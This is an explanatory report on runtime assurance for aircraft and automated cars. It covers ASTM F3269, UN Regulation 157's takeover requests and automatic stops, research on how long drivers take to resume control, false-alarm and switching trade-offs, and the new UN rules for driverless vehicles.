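The relevant aviation standard is ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It presents runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, in which the developer must establish that a function is safe before it flies. The standard covers complex functions and commercial software not developed to traditional aerospace standards. Earlier versions covered only unmanned aircraft.

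Run time assurance has an obvious use in machine learning. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly and relies on the surrounding architecture to keep that behavior from affecting safety. Developers must therefore show that the monitor, the switch and the backup work. These are simpler than the learned component, but a mistake in any of them undermines the protection. The standard describes a design method, so a developer who follows it still needs evidence that a particular aircraft's model and backup are correct.

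### Automated lane keeping

Cars with automated lane keeping usually prompt a person to take over before switching to a fallback. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for systems that steer, accelerate and brake within a lane for long periods without input from the driver. The 01 series of amendments, in force since January 2023, raised the speed limit for these systems from 60 to 130 km/h. Above 60 km/h, the car must be able to change lanes during an automatic stop so that it can reach a safer place than its current lane.

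The driver can switch the system on only within approved operating conditions. The road must have a physical barrier between directions and no pedestrians or cyclists, the weather and the road must be suitable, and the car must detect that the driver is belted in and available. The system must ask the driver to take over, in what the regulation calls a transition demand, in these cases among others:

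- **A planned event**, such as the motorway exit. The request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver never responds.
- **An unplanned event**, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. The request must come as soon as the system detects it.
- **A failure** that prevents the system from meeting the regulation. The request must be immediate.
- **An absent driver**, meaning one who unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.
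- **An unavailable driver.** At least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, must each have shown within the past 30 seconds that the driver is available. If they haven't, the car gives a warning, and after 15 seconds without a suitable response it makes the request.

The car keeps driving itself after the request. The table shows what happens at 130 km/h if the driver does nothing, assuming the car holds its speed until it starts slowing to a stop.

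| Time since the request | What the car does | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a warning with a sound or vibration, and turns off any film or game on its screens | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Strengthens the warning and adds vibration if there was none | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre and turns on the hazard lights | 361 m |
| About 19 s | Comes to a stop | 524 m |

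A minimum-risk manoeuvre is an automatic stop in the safest place the car can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane. The car should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², the rate used for the last row. The driver can take back control at any point. Otherwise the system switches itself off once the car has stopped, and the driver can't use it again until the engine is restarted.

For a planned event such as an exit, the request to take over has to come early enough for the car to wait ten seconds for the driver and then brake to a stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h, with braking at 4 m/s², that is at least 524 m before the exit.

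If braking at less than 5 m/s² would not prevent an imminent collision, the system must brake as hard as necessary or swerve, without waiting for the driver to respond. It must also be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which it operates.

Under Regulation 157, the lane-keeping system normally performs the stop itself, rather than a separate, verified controller as in Simplex. After a severe failure the car may begin the stop immediately, but the regulation allows for the possibility that a system in that condition no longer meets its requirements. The evidence also differs, because the manufacturer has to satisfy an inspection body through documents, track tests and road tests. Where no specific rule applies, the benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. No theorem covers the whole car, and there is no stated α or δ.

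GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a register of changes to the regulation, summarises four later supplements on matters such as lane changes and electromagnetic interference. None of the summaries mentions a change to the ten-second wait or the automatic stop.

### How long drivers take

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, defines takeover time as the interval between the takeover request and the start of manual driving. It cites a mean of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases from the research literature, with the means of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Across 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, it cites a mean of 1.14 seconds, with the manufacturers' means ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The review finds no agreement on a single takeover time that suits every situation.

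Even the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds is too slow for an emergency. At 30 m/s, a car travels 82 m in that time. If the system asked for help only when the clear distance had fallen to 78 m, the car would hit the obstacle before an average driver took over. To leave 75 m for braking, the request would have to come 157 m before the obstacle for a driver who needs 2.72 seconds, 375 m for one who needs ten and 675 m for one who needs twenty. The system may be able to give that much notice of a motorway exit, but not of a load falling off a lorry.

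A driver can also take the controls before understanding the traffic. Under one common reading of the definition, the request ends at the first visible sign that the driver is physically returning to the controls, such as a hand on the wheel. The UK government's *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge* reports studies in which drivers took between 3 and 20 seconds to respond, and longer for tasks such as reading road signs or anticipating what would happen next. A driver could therefore end the request by taking the wheel after two seconds and still not have noticed a car in the next lane.

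Researchers judge the quality of a takeover by what the car does afterwards. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) measured the shortest time to collision, the hardest braking and the largest turn of the steering wheel. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) concludes that a driver's mental load and spare capacity matter more to the quality of a takeover than awareness does. It cites an earlier study in which awareness before the takeover had no significant effect on collision risk, while mental stress made the outcome worse.

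Giving drivers more time to take control helps only those who use it. In *The Impact of Transition Window Duration on Nominal Transitions of Control*, drivers had to begin taking over within a few seconds to succeed, even when they had more time. Drivers who looked at the road early or put a hand on the wheel early were more likely to succeed. A driver who has done nothing after five seconds is therefore unlikely to take over successfully in the next five.

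Some drivers won't respond to a takeover request. If a driver falls asleep at 130 km/h and the manufacturer uses the longest intervals that Regulation 157 allows for checking availability, the car could take 30 seconds to notice, warn the driver for 15 seconds, then request a takeover and wait another 10 seconds. It would travel about 2 km before starting to stop, which is tolerable only because the system is still driving. The simulator study in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* allowed drivers to sleep and gave them 30 seconds' notice, but it also ended with an automatic stop.

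### Switching too early or too often

A designer could make the car safer by always assuming bad brakes or a wet road, but the backup would then take over in ordinary traffic. Regulation 157 allows a car at 60 km/h to follow another at 26.7 m. If the designer assumes that the car ahead could stop dead and that the following car can brake at 6 m/s², the required gap is 24.8 m and the main controller stays in control. If the designer assumes braking of only 4 m/s², the required gap is 36.4 m, and the backup will brake unexpectedly every time the car follows at the permitted distance, which is a hazard for vehicles behind.

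A monitor that checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm on only one check in 100,000 would make a car brake unnecessarily about once every three hours.

The simple rule can also switch back too soon. Suppose the backup takes over at 78 m and slows the car from 30 to 29 m/s, which uses 4.9 m. The clear distance is now 73.1 m, just above the 73.0 m threshold for the lower speed, so the rule would return control to the main controller. If that controller sped up again, the backup would have to brake a moment later. To avoid this, designers can require a wider margin for returning control than for taking it away. They can instead use a filter that corrects the main controller's commands gradually as danger approaches, rather than replacing them all at once.

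Automatic stops have their own risks. A car that stops in a motorway lane to avoid a situation it can't handle becomes an obstacle for other drivers, and it hasn't reached its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most monitors check only local safety, such as avoiding a collision or staying on the road. It adds a check on whether a high-level command still leaves the vehicle able to complete its route within its remaining budget and without entering restricted areas.

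### New rules for cars without a fallback driver

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers must have audited safety management and monitor their vehicles in use. In a meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese official who helped lead the drafting explained that the rules rely less on fixed tests than Regulation 157 does, and more on safety management, monitoring and a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence.

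The new regulation, provisionally numbered 185, is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. The regulation will then count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them have objected. Regulation 157 will still apply to lane-keeping systems approved under it. A proposed supplement in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt systems approved under the new regulation from Regulation 157.

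The new rules distinguish between features that need a "fallback user" and features that don't. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article from the vehicle-security company Autocrypt, explains that for the first kind, the system must check that the person is ready before it hands over control, and must bring the car to a safe state if nobody responds. The second kind has no driver to take over. Under a guidance text proposed in April 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), both kinds must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules once the car has left its approved operating conditions.
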